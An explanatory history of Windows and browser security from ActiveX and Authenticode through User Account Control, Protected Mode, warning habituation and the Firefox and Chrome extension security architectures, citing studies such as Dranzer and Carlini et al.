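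Seltzer saw a hostile ActiveX control demonstrated at Sun's JavaOne conference and thought the demonstration was dishonest. The browser displayed all its usual warnings, but the presenter hit Enter so fast that the audience hardly saw them. His complaint about the presenter is fair, but the demonstration also showed how little effort it took to get past the warnings.

### The Quicken demonstration

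On 28 January 1997 the Chaos Computer Club, a hacker group from Hamburg, showed on German television how an ActiveX control could steal money. *Electronic Funds Transfer without stealing PIN/TAN* (Weber-Wulff, 1997) relays a Berlin newspaper's account of how it worked. The control looked for Quicken, a popular personal finance program, and had it save a transfer order with the user's other pending payments.

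Wingfield (1997) explained in *ActiveX used as hacking tool* that the money would move the next time the user logged on to a banking service. The bank protected transfers with a personal identification number and a transaction number, but the thieves needed neither, because they could wait for the account holder to do the banking and use Quicken as a confused deputy.

The club hadn't signed its control. Internet Explorer would not have installed it at the high security setting, so the demonstration worked only on someone who had lowered the setting and then accepted the control. Cornelius Willis, a Microsoft product manager, said the lesson was that users should not run anonymous code. Later that February, Microsoft started a campaign to educate users about downloaded programs, stressing that applets, plug-ins and controls all carried significant risks.

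Willis's advice would have stopped this control, but not one from a thief willing to spend $20 on a signature. Exploder had already shown that VeriSign could not predict what a publisher would sign. Once a control was running, Windows had no mechanism to stop it from accessing Quicken.

It was also easier to accept a control than to keep refusing it. Donnerhacke wrote that Internet Explorer didn't remember refusals, so a user who chose not to trust Microsoft had to dismiss a dialog every couple of seconds while working on Microsoft's website. His conclusion that every user must have lowered the security level or accepted some control by accident is surely too sweeping, but the repeated dialogs did put pressure on users, much like the pressure that made Word users turn off the macro warning.

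### Certificates in Microsoft's name

Authenticode depended on VeriSign to verify publishers' identities. At the launch in 1996, Microsoft said the application process "eliminates any worry" about impostors. On 29 and 30 January 2001, VeriSign issued two commercial certificates in the name "Microsoft Corporation" to someone who falsely claimed to work for Microsoft.

Microsoft's *Erroneous VeriSign-Issued Digital Certificates Pose Spoofing Hazard* (2001) explains that the impostor could use the matching private keys to sign ActiveX controls or Office macros, and the user would see a dialog naming Microsoft as the publisher. Windows assigned trust to individual certificates, not to names, so even people who had chosen to trust Microsoft would get a prompt the first time they encountered one of the false certificates. The prompt was of limited help because checking the publisher's name would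 have encouraged a careful user to accept. Microsoft told people to open the certificate and check its date of issue, since the company had received no genuine certificates on the two days when the false ones were issued.

VeriSign found the fraud during routine screening, blamed human error, and told Microsoft in mid-March. It had already revoked both certificates, but a browser needs the address of the revocation list to check it, and VeriSign had left that address out of its code-signing certificates. No browser could find the list automatically, so more than four years after Exploder, Internet Explorer's normal mechanism still could not detect that VeriSign had revoked a certificate.

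The security newsletter *Crypto-Gram* claimed that Windows had no certificate revocation features. Microsoft's *Response to Inaccurate Crypto-Gram Article on VeriSign Certificates* (2001) called this false and dated the features to 1998 for Windows NT and early 1999 for Windows 95 and 98. Microsoft was right that the code existed. But its emergency update had to include a copy of the revocation list, add software to consult it, and turn on revocation checking for publishers' certificates in Internet Explorer, so the existing features had evidently given users little protection.

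Microsoft issued the update for every version of Windows since 1995, including those it no longer supported. Customers who later upgraded to one of the versions then on sale had to install it again. The update came too late for anyone who had already accepted a program signed with one of the certificates, because that program could have taken over the computer on its first run. Netscape told the CERT Coordination Center (2001) that its browser did not run ActiveX controls, so its users were not exposed to forged ones.

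### Honest controls in hostile pages

Exploder, the Quicken control and the false certificates all concern attackers who write or sign their own code. In August 2000, experts including people from Microsoft and the US National Security Agency met in Pittsburgh for the CERT workshop. Very few openly malicious controls existed, and the experts judged that Authenticode gave about as much protection against them as anyone could reasonably expect. They were significantly more worried about attackers "repurposing" legitimate controls.

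Any web page can call a control and choose the data it works on. O'Reilly gives the example of a control that a large computer company wrote and signed to delete temporary files after an installation. The control takes the file name from the web page, so an attacker can put the same control on another page with the name of an important Windows file, and the control will delete that file. The company was honest and the signature is genuine, but the control has acted as a confused deputy, as Hardy's compiler did when a customer gave it the name of the billing file.

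Kevin McCurley described in RISKS Digest how a page on a site called DigiCrime used a control from Microsoft's home page for several weeks in 1997. A visitor's browser displayed an official-looking certificate from Microsoft, which was accurate because Microsoft had written the code. The control ran without notice on a second visit, or on a first visit if the person had already downloaded it from Microsoft's site.

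This weakens the defence that a control was no worse than any installed program. A card game bought in a shop usually gets its input from the person playing it. David Hopwood, also in RISKS Digest, observed that on Unix systems only servers and programs with special privileges were normally worth attacking through their input, whereas ActiveX made every signed control worth attacking. An attacker who found a suitable bug could run code under someone else's signature, and an investigation would lead only to the publisher of the faulty control. Dik (1997) noted that such an attack needed only one signed control with a buffer overflow, a bug that lets overlong input overwrite a program's memory.

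A valid signature proves who signed the code, as far as the certification authority's checks are reliable, and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove that the code is safe, and it does not cover the data a web page later passes to the control. Holland (1997) told Leach that an unsigned program can be free of security holes, while well-meant, untampered code is routinely full of them.

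The signature on a flawed control also remains valid after the publisher releases a fix. An attacker who has kept a copy of the old version can offer it to people who don't have the new one, and the dialog will show them a respected company's name. Hopwood thought the publisher's only real remedy was to get the new version onto every computer that used ActiveX, since any of them could be attacked. Even that was not enough with Internet Explorer 3.0, because a bug let a page make the browser download the old version anyway.

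In one of the known flaws listed by the workshop, Microsoft's own signature made matters worse. A component called the Active Setup control always trusted packages that Microsoft had signed, so it could apparently install them from a web page without a prompt. Microsoft fixed this by treating its own packages like any other company's.

### "Safe for scripting"

Most components on a Windows computer were not meant for web pages, so Internet Explorer checked for two labels to keep pages from misusing them. "Safe for initialization" meant a control would do no harm whatever starting values a page gave it. "Safe for scripting" meant a script on a page could use any of the control's functions, in any order and with any data, without damaging the system or compromising the user's security. If a control lacked the relevant label, the browser would ask the user or refuse, depending on its settings.

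The author of each control decided whether it deserved the labels. CERT Coordination Center's *Office 2000 UA Control incorrectly marked safe for scripting* (2000) describes the scripting label as the author's assertion that the control has implemented its own sandbox. Microsoft had decided against building one sandbox for all controls, so it needed every publisher to build its own. The workshop considered even a single sandbox difficult, and cited recent flaws in Netscape's Java code.

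A control could also use its own code, instead of a fixed label, to report to the browser whether it was safe, so an administrator could not tell in advance what it would report. The workshop report pointed out that a developer could write a control that was available to scripts only on Tuesdays.

Developers used the "safe for scripting" label generously. One workshop speaker counted the controls on three computers and found the label on 66 of 84 on a Windows 98 home machine, 64 of 94 on a Windows NT workstation, and 46 of 144 on a newer Windows 2000 system. A web page could call any of the labelled controls without downloading anything, so the browser would not check a signature or ask the user for consent to install.

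Scriptlet.typelib, a developer tool included with Internet Explorer 4.0 and 5.0, was wrongly labeled "safe for scripting". The label let any web page use the control to create and change files on the user's disk. The control was meant to write files, so it had no bug in the usual sense. Microsoft's *Patch Available for "scriptlet.typelib/Eyedog" Vulnerability* (1999) announced a patch on 31 August 1999 that removed the label, which made Internet Explorer ask the user before loading the control.

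Two email viruses, Bubbleboy and kak, exploited this control. Outlook 2000 and Outlook Express 5 used Internet Explorer to display formatted messages, so a victim could be infected just by viewing one, without opening an attachment. CIAC's reassurance from the "Good Times" days, that mail programs only display messages, was no longer true. CERT's *Exploitation of "Scriptlet.Typelib" ActiveX Control* (2000) says that CERT first heard of kak infections in late February 2000, almost six months after the patch, and was still hearing of new ones that June.

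The Office 2000 control undid Microsoft's work on macro security. It ran the "Show Me" feature, in which Office help operated the menus to demonstrate a task. The control had a valid Microsoft signature, but Microsoft had wrongly labelled it safe for scripting, so a web page could use it to open the macro security dialog and select Low. The page could then link to a document with hostile macros, which would run without confirmation. With the default settings of Internet Explorer 5 and Outlook 2000, an email could do the same without the victim opening an attachment or accepting a warning.

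A single flawed control on the computer could therefore defeat Word 2000's High default for macros. Microsoft published a fix on 12 May 2000, about a week after ILOVEYOU began to spread. The new version of the control could no longer operate Office's menus, so "Show Me" stopped working. Microsoft labelled this version safe for scripting as well.

### The kill bit

Removing a dangerous control did not always solve the problem, because a page could offer it again. In May 1999 Microsoft released a patch that deleted an old control and its registry entry. The control could list the files on a user's disk. The notes from the CERT workshop include the question of whether an attacker could reinstall it.

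Microsoft responded with the *kill bit*, a Windows registry value stored under a control's class identifier that stops Internet Explorer from loading the control. Reinstalling the control does not remove the kill bit, which applies in every security zone. Microsoft set it for Eyedog, a diagnostic control with a buffer overflow, in the same patch that fixed scriptlet.typelib.

Unlike certificate revocation, the kill bit could block a single control without contacting VeriSign. But it helped only after someone had found the flaw and users had received the setting. It also applied only to Internet Explorer, although other programs could load controls too. Because it blocked an identifier rather than a version, a publisher who repaired a blocked control would need to give it a new identifier.

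Administrators in organisations could set Internet Explorer to run only controls on an approved list. They could also edit the registry entry that set where the browser looked for new controls, removing the instruction to use the address given in the web page and replacing Microsoft's sites with a company server, so that browsers never fetched controls from the internet. These settings reversed the default by blocking unknown controls until somebody approved them. Home users had no administrator to draw up a list. They could set the browser to ask before running a control, though the workshop report admitted that the safe answer to the prompt was not always clear. Switching off ActiveX altogether would have stopped Microsoft's Windows Update site from working, because the site, which delivered security patches, was built on an ActiveX control.

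### The Dranzer study

In 2005 Seltzer wrote that the important Internet Explorer flaws involving ActiveX could be counted on two hands. The workshop's list had more than thirty entries in 2000. Some were minor, such as revealing the number of messages in a mail folder, but at least a dozen would have let an attacker run commands or write files. Neither count measures the share of all controls that were flawed.

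Dormann and Plakosh, of CERT, came closer to measuring it in *Vulnerability Detection in ActiveX Controls through Automated Fuzz Testing* (2008). They built Dranzer, a tool for *fuzz testing*, which means feeding a program malformed input to see whether it breaks. To find controls, they collected help-forum posts containing reports from HijackThis, a program that lists what is installed in a browser. Download addresses in the reports led them to 5,956 controls, which they installed on a virtual machine with no internet connection.

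Of the 5,956 controls, 3,097 (52%) had at least one of the two safety labels, and 2,097 of those had both. Dranzer tested the labelled controls by calling their functions with about 10,000 copies of the letter x for each text argument and −1 for each whole-number argument. The tool also tried overlong text as a starting value, and recorded the results.

| Result | Controls | Share of those labelled safe |
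|---|---|---|
| Passed | 1,779 | 57% |
| Hung | 613 | 20% |
| Crashed | 705 | 23% |
| Crashed in a way that looked exploitable (included in the row above) | 284 | 9% |

Not every crash gives an attacker control of a computer. Dormann and Plakosh counted a crash as probably exploitable if the program had tried to execute code at an invalid address, if the test program's own error handling had not caught the crash, or if the program had tried to use a memory address made from the test data. If that address was made up of x's from the test data, for instance, an attacker could probably substitute a useful one.

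People post HijackThis reports when their browsers misbehave, so the sample probably contained more spyware and shoddy software than an average computer. Dormann and Plakosh also inferred from the type of crash that the 284 controls were exploitable, without building an attack for each. But they looked only for the simplest overflows, and Dranzer could not detect a control that worked correctly but did something dangerous, so scriptlet.typelib's ability to write files would not have counted as a failure.

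Even a rate well below 9% would have been serious, because an attacker needs only one flawed control. If the roughly 9% rate held for the controls on users' computers, and flaws occurred independently, a person with ten labelled controls would have about a 62% chance of having at least one that looked exploitable. An attacker could also offer a flawed control to people who didn't already have it and were willing to accept it because of the publisher's name.

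Dormann and Plakosh advised people to disable ActiveX for internet sites, and criticized Microsoft for leaving it on by default. By then Microsoft had added more prompts to Internet Explorer and had begun using Protected Mode to run the browser with less than the user's full authority. Microsoft took much longer to switch ActiveX off by default in Office.

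## Security prompts and low-privilege browsing, 2001–2013

Windows XP, released in 2001, could give each user of a computer different rights. Few home users benefited, because the setup process steered them towards administrator accounts, which can change any part of the system. Companies had trouble avoiding such accounts too. Russinovich explains in *Inside Windows Vista User Account Control* that some had to make travelling staff administrators just so they could change the time zone, which XP treated as a change to the system clock. If an administrator accepted a hostile ActiveX control in Internet Explorer, the control could alter Windows itself.

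Over the next decade Microsoft tried two responses: asking users better questions, and giving the browser less authority so that a wrong answer would do less harm.

### The information bar

In the early 2000s, a hostile page could repeat the installation prompt for a control each time the user declined it. Microsoft's *Internet Explorer Untrusted Publishers Mitigations* explains that people might eventually accept out of frustration. The signature dialog had a box for always trusting a publisher but none for never trusting one, and as a result many users installed software just to stop the prompts. Donnerhacke had made much the same complaint in 1997.

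Microsoft changed how Internet Explorer installed ActiveX controls in Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, released in August 2004. When a page called for a control that was not on the computer, the browser blocked it and showed a thin strip, the information bar, between the toolbar and the page. According to Microsoft's *IE in XP SP2 (Part 2)*, written by one of the browser's developers, the signature dialog appeared only after the user clicked the bar, chose to install the control from a menu, and let the page reload. Users could ignore the bar and keep reading, and it disappeared when they moved to another page.

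The old dialog, like Word 97's macro warning, blocked people's work until they answered, so a hasty click could install a program. Ignoring the information bar had the same effect as refusing. In *IE in Windows XP SP2*, Chor compared the change to taking the doorknob off the outside of a front door.

The service pack also limited each page to one prompt per control and refused unsigned controls by default. Some publishers had filled the names shown in the dialog with marketing text, and the service pack shortened names that were too long. Microsoft's *IE in XP SP2 (Part 1)* used the word "finally!" to introduce the new dialog's option never to install software from a given publisher.

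In *Part 5* of Microsoft's guide to Windows XP Service Pack 2, Andersen and Abella (2004) expected fewer people to install code by accident. They were probably right, but the Information Bar did little to protect someone who wanted the ActiveX control. A page could promise a video to anyone who clicked, and the dialog that followed still showed a general warning, a file name and a publisher, little more evidence than users had in 1996.

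### Switching off controls already on the computer

The information bar mainly dealt with controls that a page tried to install. Most computers already had dozens of controls that any page could call, as the CERT workshop had found. Microsoft disabled most of these in Internet Explorer 7, released in 2006, with a feature called ActiveX Opt-in. When a page tried to use a disabled control, the information bar named the control and its publisher, and the user could allow it.

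Microsoft exempted some controls so that ordinary browsing would still work. Microsoft's *Event 1026* lists the exemptions as common controls that the company considered carefully designed, controls people had used before upgrading, and controls they downloaded through the new browser. The Register (2006) reported that developers could also use the registry to approve in advance a control they installed as part of a larger program. Microsoft conceded to The Register that an attacker might persuade someone to re-enable a flawed control.

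In July 2009 Microsoft dealt with a buffer overflow in its Video control that a hostile page could exploit. The control carried a safety label, although Microsoft had never intended it for web pages. Microsoft's *Internet Explorer’s ActiveX Security Mitigations in Use* says that Internet Explorer 6 offered no protection until users received the kill bit, whereas Internet Explorer 7 disabled the control by default. This opt-in approach, unlike the kill bit, protected users before anyone knew of a defect, because it disabled controls they had never used.

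Internet Explorer 8 added per-site approval, so an ActiveX control the user had allowed on one website no longer ran automatically on others. Customers often asked Microsoft why it did not drop ActiveX altogether, and it replied that many websites would work badly or not at all without it.

### User Account Control

Windows Vista, which Microsoft finished in November 2006, changed how programs ran under administrator accounts. Fathi reports in *User Account Control* that about 75% of computers outside companies had a single account with full administrator rights. User Account Control (UAC) let people keep these accounts but stopped programs from automatically inheriting their full rights.

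When an administrator logged on, Vista created two access tokens, one with full rights and one with an ordinary user's rights. Programs normally started with the ordinary token. If a program needed to change the system, Windows dimmed the screen and asked for approval in a dialog that other programs could not draw over. If the user agreed, Windows started the program with the full token.

UAC restricted what a program could do to Windows, but a program with the ordinary token still had the rest of the user's authority. Melissa read address books and sent mail, neither of which needs administrator rights. Russinovich wrote in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* that ordinary rights were enough for most purposes of malicious software, including stealing or deleting all of a user's data.

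Russinovich also warned against treating the prompt as a secure barrier. The dialog identified the program requesting administrator rights, but didn't show what the program would do or which other files it would load. Malware already on the computer could wait for the user to install an unsigned program and replace its Setup.exe with a malicious one, and the dialog would look the same.

Microsoft mainly wanted UAC to stop developers from demanding rights their programs didn't need, and it had a large effect. According to Fathi, the number of different programs and tasks that produced prompts fell from 775,312 in Vista's first months to 168,149 in August 2008.

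### Integrity levels and Protected Mode

Vista also introduced *integrity levels*, which let Windows treat two programs differently even when the same person had started both. Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* and Russinovich's article on Vista explain how they work:

1. Windows records a level in each process's access token. The main levels are low, medium, high and system. Ordinary programs run at medium and those with administrator rights at high.
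2. Files and registry keys have levels too. Windows treats a file without a label as medium, and gives a low label to any file that a low process creates.
3. When a process tries to open a file, Windows compares the two levels before it checks the user's permissions.
4. If the process wants to change the file and has the lower level, Windows refuses, even if the file belongs to the user.
5. If the process only wants to read the file, Windows goes on to the ordinary permission check. The process usually passes, because it runs under the user's account.

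Internet Explorer 7 used this mechanism for *Protected Mode*, which ran the browser at the low level. ActiveX controls and toolbars ran inside the browser's process, so they ran at the low level too. Friedman says in *Protected Mode in Vista IE7* that the aim was to contain an attacker who had defeated every other defence and was already running code in the browser. That code could not install software, alter the user's documents or put a program in the Startup folder.

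A browser sometimes legitimately has to do these things, so Microsoft added two helper processes called brokers. When someone saved a web page among their documents, a medium-level broker wrote the file, usually after asking the user. A high-level broker installed new controls and always asked first. Many older add-ons were designed to write anywhere, so Windows redirected some of their changes to a private copy of the file and left the original unchanged.

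One reader told Friedman that a child desperate to download a game would click "OK", and urged Microsoft to reduce what controls could do instead of adding dialogs. Protected Mode reduced what controls could do but also added dialogs. It set fixed limits on code running inside the browser, but the user could still let that code exceed them by approving a broker's request.

Udupa's *Protected Mode for IE7 in Windows Vista* notes that Microsoft left Protected Mode off for sites on the user's trusted list. Turning off UAC also turned off Protected Mode, so people who disabled UAC because its prompts annoyed them lost a protection that mostly worked without prompts.

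### What Protected Mode left exposed

The table compares what an attacker's code could do from inside the browser, assuming the user approved nothing else and the attacker had no second flaw to exploit.

| Action | Internet Explorer 6 | Internet Explorer 7 in Protected Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Change or delete the user's documents | Yes | No |
| Make a program start at every logon | Yes | No |
| Read the user's documents | Yes | Yes |
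| Use websites where the user is logged in | Yes | Yes |
| Send data over the internet | Yes | Yes |

In *Protected Mode in Internet Explorer*, Tomonaga (2015) checked a file's permissions and confirmed that malware running at a low integrity level could read the file but not write to it. Tomonaga concluded that Protected Mode could stop malware from surviving a restart but was not robust against information theft. By then Internet Explorer had a stronger version, Enhanced Protected Mode.

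Microsoft deliberately let low-integrity processes read data at higher integrity levels. Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?* states that the mechanism was not intended as a sandbox and that preventing disclosure was not one of its goals. Windows programs constantly share information, for example through copy and paste, and Microsoft feared that rigid barriers would break existing software. Windows did protect the memory of running programs, where a low-integrity process might otherwise have found passwords.

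Users' website accounts were harder to protect. A site recognizes a returning user by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and sends back. The browser needs its cookies to work, so Microsoft kept them in a folder that a low-integrity process could read and write. Code that had taken over the browser could therefore act on any website where the user was logged in, for example by reading webmail or placing an order. Windows could not put integrity labels on those messages and accounts because they were on other companies' servers.

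### Habituation

People respond less and less to something that keeps happening without consequence, which psychologists call *habituation*. A user who has approved fifty harmless prompts has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and may click before reading it.

In Vista's first months, people saw a UAC prompt in half of their sessions, which Fathi defines as the time from logon to logoff or 24 hours. After Vista's first service pack, this fell to a third. Windows produced about 40% of the prompts. Downloading a program often produced two in a row, one from Internet Explorer and one from UAC. Home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after the service pack, and Fathi worried that they were answering out of habit.

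The approval rate alone is weak evidence that users approved prompts out of habit, because most prompts were for programs they wanted to run. If one prompt in 1,000 came from malware, a user who judged every prompt correctly would still approve 99.9% of them. A user who spent ten seconds reading each of those 1,000 prompts would need nearly three hours to catch the one bad program, and might still not recognize it.

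In a laboratory study by Microsoft, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a UAC dialog, and some did not remember seeing one at all. When Microsoft tested new designs that highlighted verified publishers and showed where a file had come from, 83% could explain the dialog, though explaining it is easier than judging whether the program is safe. Fathi does not give the number of participants in either test, but the difference is so large that the wording and layout of the old dialog must have been part of the problem.

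Microsoft also tested whether people needed so many prompts. DeVaan's *Update on UAC* describes a trial with an early version of Windows 7 in which half the users got every prompt, as in Vista. The other half got prompts when programs tried to make changes, but not when they changed Windows settings themselves. People became irritated once they saw more than two prompts in a session, which happened in about one session in seven in the first group and one in 24 in the second. Microsoft found no meaningful difference in how often its Defender software removed malware from the two groups' computers.

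Microsoft made the reduced set the default in Windows 7. The trial suggests that the extra prompts gave little protection, though Defender could count only the malware it recognized. The trial does not show that all UAC prompts were useless, because both groups still had to approve third-party programs that requested administrator rights.

### Warnings that people heeded

By 2013 many security experts thought that users ignored every warning. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, checked this against more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome had shown during ordinary browsing. Some warned of malware or of phishing sites, which impersonate other websites to steal passwords. Others, called SSL warnings, appeared when the browser could not confirm that it had a secure connection to the right website.

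| Warning | How often users continued anyway |
|---|---|
| Firefox, malware and phishing | A tenth of the time |
| Chrome, malware and phishing | A quarter |
| Firefox, SSL | A third |
| Chrome, SSL | About 70% |

Akhawe and Felt concluded that warnings can work and that designers should not give up on them. The gap between the Firefox and Chrome SSL warnings suggests that design affects how people respond, although the two browsers may also have attracted different kinds of people. Google later ran a field experiment within Chrome, which avoids comparing the users of different browsers. A new SSL warning that visually promoted the safe choice raised the share of people who turned back by nearly 30 percentage points. After Google released it to everyone, that share rose from 37% to 62%.

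These results are evidence against the view that people click through every warning. But they do not show that the UAC prompt or the macro warning worked, because a browser shows a malware warning only when it has evidence against a particular website. Word and Vista showed their prompts without having found anything wrong, so users had to judge the risk themselves. An SSL warning falls in between, because the browser has detected a real fault, but often one caused by a careless website owner rather than an attacker.

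Refusing a UAC prompt is also more disruptive than turning back from a suspicious website, because the user has to abandon the program they just tried to start, whereas they can usually find another website.

Making a prompt less frequent is not enough if it appears regardless of danger and refusing it means giving up something the user wants. Android phones at the time showed a list of permissions each time a user installed an app, which most people do much less often than they visit web pages. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed others in a laboratory. In the survey, 17.5% claimed to look at the permissions. In the laboratory, 17% looked at them while installing an app and 42% did not know they existed, according to a presentation by Egelman (2012), one of the researchers.

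In Egelman's walk-through of choosing an app, the user saw the permissions at step ten, after the description. By then the user had more or less decided, and could refuse a permission only by cancelling the installation.

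## Browser extensions move from full authority to declared permissions, 2004–2012

While Microsoft was taking authority away from Internet Explorer, the extensions in Firefox could do almost anything the user could. Developers wrote them mostly in JavaScript, the language web pages use for their scripts, but extensions could open the user's files, which a page's scripts normally cannot do. According to a bug report filed with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, an installed extension could, among other things, read and write files, start other programs and read the browser's stored passwords in plain text. The report includes a prediction that malware writers would take an interest, because extensions "look innocuous but run at full trust once installed".

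A user called z0rg0n had already asked Mozilla to limit extensions' access in about 2003, in a bug tracker request titled *Limited-privilege extensions*. Under the proposal, an extension for browsing local files would get access to the rest of the system, but one that rearranged tabs would not. Someone replied that Mozilla treated an installed extension as part of the browser, and that people should not install extensions they didn't trust. They added that nearly all extensions, even those that only changed tabs, needed full access to save a preference. Mozilla closed the request as fixed about 14 years later.

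### Honest extensions and hostile pages

In July 2005, users of Greasemonkey found that trusting the developer was not enough. This popular Firefox extension let people run small scripts that changed the websites they visited. One script, Book Burro, showed other shops' prices next to a book on Amazon. To fetch those prices, it had to get around the *same-origin policy*, the browser rule that stops a page's scripts from reading data from other websites. Greasemonkey supplied a function that could load data from any address.

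Willison (2005), in *Understanding the Greasemonkey vulnerability*, explains how a hostile page could steal that function. Greasemonkey attached it to the page for a moment, ran the user's scripts, and removed it before most of the page's own scripts started. But JavaScript in Firefox had a feature called "watch", which ran code whenever something changed a chosen object. A page could watch for the function and use it as soon as it appeared. The function also accepted addresses of files on the user's disk, so the page could list folders and read any file, which made Greasemonkey a confused deputy. Its developers disabled the function in an emergency release. Naraine (2005), in *Greasemonkey Flaw Prompts Critical Uninstall Warning*, reports that they also told people to uninstall every earlier version.

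Greasemonkey was one of several popular extensions with serious security flaws. For *Vulnerable extensions survey* (2009), Palant spent about ten hours reviewing 78 of the 100 most popular Firefox extensions and found severe flaws in 14. These flaws typically let a web page take over the browser, and the whole computer if the user ran Firefox as an administrator.

In *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities*, Barth, Felt and colleagues (2010) analysed 25 popular Firefox extensions to see how much of this authority they needed. They found that 22 of them (88%) could have worked with less than full privileges, but 76% used programming interfaces more powerful than their task required. Mozilla therefore could not simply withdraw the excess authority. If the interface for saving a preference also gives access to everything else, blocking it breaks harmless extensions too. The sample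 was small, but it supported building a new extension system with narrower interfaces, and Google adopted Barth and colleagues' proposed design for Chrome.

### How Chrome contained a hostile page

One of the designers was Aaron Boodman, who had created Greasemonkey. In *Content scripts in Chromium*, Boodman (2009) found that about three-quarters of that week's top 20 Firefox extensions mainly changed web pages rather than the browser. Chrome divided each extension into *content scripts*, which run inside web pages and can change them, and a *core* (also called the background page), which holds the extension's special powers and is kept separate from web pages. The developer listed those powers in the manifest.

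Take an imaginary extension that highlights the names of the user's Gmail contacts on any web page. Its content script runs everywhere, and its manifest lets the core contact Gmail but no other site. An attacker who runs a hostile page and wants the user's mail and bank details would face these obstacles:

1. Chrome runs the page in a sandboxed process that cannot open files, and the same-origin policy keeps its scripts away from Gmail and the bank. The extension has more authority, so the attacker tries to use it.
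2. Chrome loads the content script into the page but keeps it in an *isolated world*. The script and the page can both read and change the visible text and buttons, but each has its own functions and variables, which the other cannot reach. The trick that worked on Greasemonkey fails.
3. The attacker still controls the text that the content script reads. If the developer carelessly runs some of that text as code, the attacker gets control of the content script. In the original design, this gave access only to the page it was on, which the attacker already controlled, and a way to send messages to the core.
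4. The core runs in a separate process and should accept only a few kinds of message, after checking each one. If it will fetch any address a content script names, the attacker can use it as a confused deputy.
5. If the attacker takes over the core as well, the manifest sets the limit. The attacker can read the user's Gmail but cannot use the core to open the bank's website, and cannot add permissions.

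Even a compromised core could not read arbitrary files or start programs unless the extension included a native plug-in. About 1.4% of extensions did, and Google reviewed those by hand before listing them.

Microsoft had left each publisher of a "safe for scripting" ActiveX control to build its own sandbox. Chrome supplied the barriers itself, so the developer of a dictionary extension could benefit from them without being a security expert.

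The design assumed that developers were honest but that their extensions had bugs. *Security in Depth* (2009), a Chromium Blog post by Barth, acknowledged that a malicious extension might record passwords and send them to a central server, but that some well-intentioned extensions do the same, so the browser cannot tell them apart by their behaviour. Against hostile developers, Google relied on its extension gallery, where it expected bad extensions to earn a poor reputation and could remove them. Installing an extension from elsewhere felt much like running a downloaded program, and Barth argued that an attacker who could persuade someone to do that might as well offer an ordinary malicious program. Seltzer had defended ActiveX on similar grounds.

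### A review of 100 extensions

In *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012) tested how well the barriers worked in practice. They took the 50 most popular extensions in Google's directory in June 2011 and 50 chosen at random, replacing four that contained native plug-ins. They used each extension while inserting malicious data into its network traffic, then read its source code to check whether outside data could end up running as code. They confirmed every flaw by building a working attack.

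They considered two kinds of attacker. One runs a hostile website or plants content on a legitimate one. The other shares a network with the user, such as café Wi-Fi, and can read and alter anything sent over HTTP, which is unencrypted. HTTPS prevents this by encrypting the traffic.

The review found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of the 100 extensions. Some flaws were exploitable by both attackers, so they appear in both of the last two columns.

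| Where the flaw was | Extensions affected | Flaws open to a website | Flaws open to a network attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 27 | 5 | 50 |
| Content script | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A website the extension changed | 17 | 6 | 14 |

Popularity was no guide to safety, since 22 of the popular extensions had flaws and 18 of the random ones.

Isolated worlds worked very well, and the review allows a nearly controlled comparison. Developers often inserted outside text into a page as HTML, a mistake that lets any script hidden in the text run. In the core, which has no isolated world, this mistake caused 20 of the 50 flaws. Six extensions made it in their content scripts, and each time the hidden script ran with the web page's authority instead of the extension's, which still left a flaw in the website but a much less dangerous one.

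Isolation did not stop a web page from triggering buttons that an extension added to it. Google's own Voice extension turned phone numbers on web pages into links and asked for confirmation before placing a call. Because the extension put the confirmation box inside the page, a hostile site could trigger both the link and the box, and make calls from the user's account without the user doing anything. Microsoft had avoided this problem in Vista by showing UAC prompts where other programs could not interfere with them.

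The split between content scripts and core was rarely needed, because few content scripts had flaws. Only two flaws let an attacker run code in a content script, and in both cases the core would fetch any web address the script requested, so the split helped only partly. Carlini and colleagues therefore examined what an attacker could do in 61 other extensions if isolation failed and the attacker took over their content scripts. The split would have fully protected the core in 62% of them. In the other 38%, the developer had left the attacker a way to misuse the core. AdBlock's content script, for example, could name a function for the core to run. The core did not check that the function was one the developer intended, so an attacker could choose the function that runs any text as code.

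The split was also meant to stop malicious websites, but most of the core's flaws exposed it to attackers on the network instead. Of the 50 core flaws, 44 came from scripts or data that the core itself fetched over HTTP, with no content script involved. Many extensions loaded Google's visitor-counting script this way. Google Dictionary fetched definitions over HTTP and inserted them into one of its own pages as HTML, so someone on the same Wi-Fi network could replace a definition with a script. A few attacks from websites also bypassed the split. The Speeddial extension copied the titles of recently closed pages into its core, so a website could get a script into the core by putting it in a page title.

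Permissions limited the damage in about half the cases. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that, without permissions, any of the 27 extensions with core flaws would have given an attacker all of the browser's privileges. Under the permissions they declared, 12 exposed every website the user visited, eight exposed private data such as browsing history or an important site such as Google, three exposed little and four exposed nothing. This is good evidence for the manifest as a second line of defence. But for users of those 12 extensions, it protected files on disk and not their webmail or bank account. Protected Mode in Internet Explorer had the same weakness.

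### From advice to rules

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether developers fetched resources over HTTPS where it was available and inserted plain text as text instead of as HTML. Neither practice requires expertise, but 31 of the 100 extensions had at least one vulnerability because their developers had not followed one or both.

Reporting the flaws to developers led to fixes, but slowly. Of the 32 developers the researchers managed to contact, 19 had fixed the reported flaws by February 2012. Seven others had acknowledged the flaws but not fully fixed them, and two of the extensions that still needed fixes were Google's. Several developers had meanwhile added new flaws.

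In July 2011, Google was relying on advice to developers. Chromium Blog's *Writing Extensions More Securely* (2011) asked them to request as few permissions as possible, avoid scripts sent over HTTP and stop inserting outside data as HTML. It also announced an optional *Content Security Policy*, a line in the manifest that specifies where an extension's scripts may come from. Chrome refuses to run scripts from anywhere else. In *Secure Chrome extensions*, West (2011) urged developers to add such a policy and called the work very straightforward. He also said the Chromium team was updating about 70 sample extensions to set a better example.

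Earlier that month, Google had also loosened the split by letting content scripts in Chrome 13 contact other websites directly with the extension's permissions. This simplified developers' code but gave more power to an attacker who took over a content script. Boodman had suggested in 2009 that fully isolated scripts could safely have such powers, and the risk seems to have been modest, given the low number of content-script flaws.

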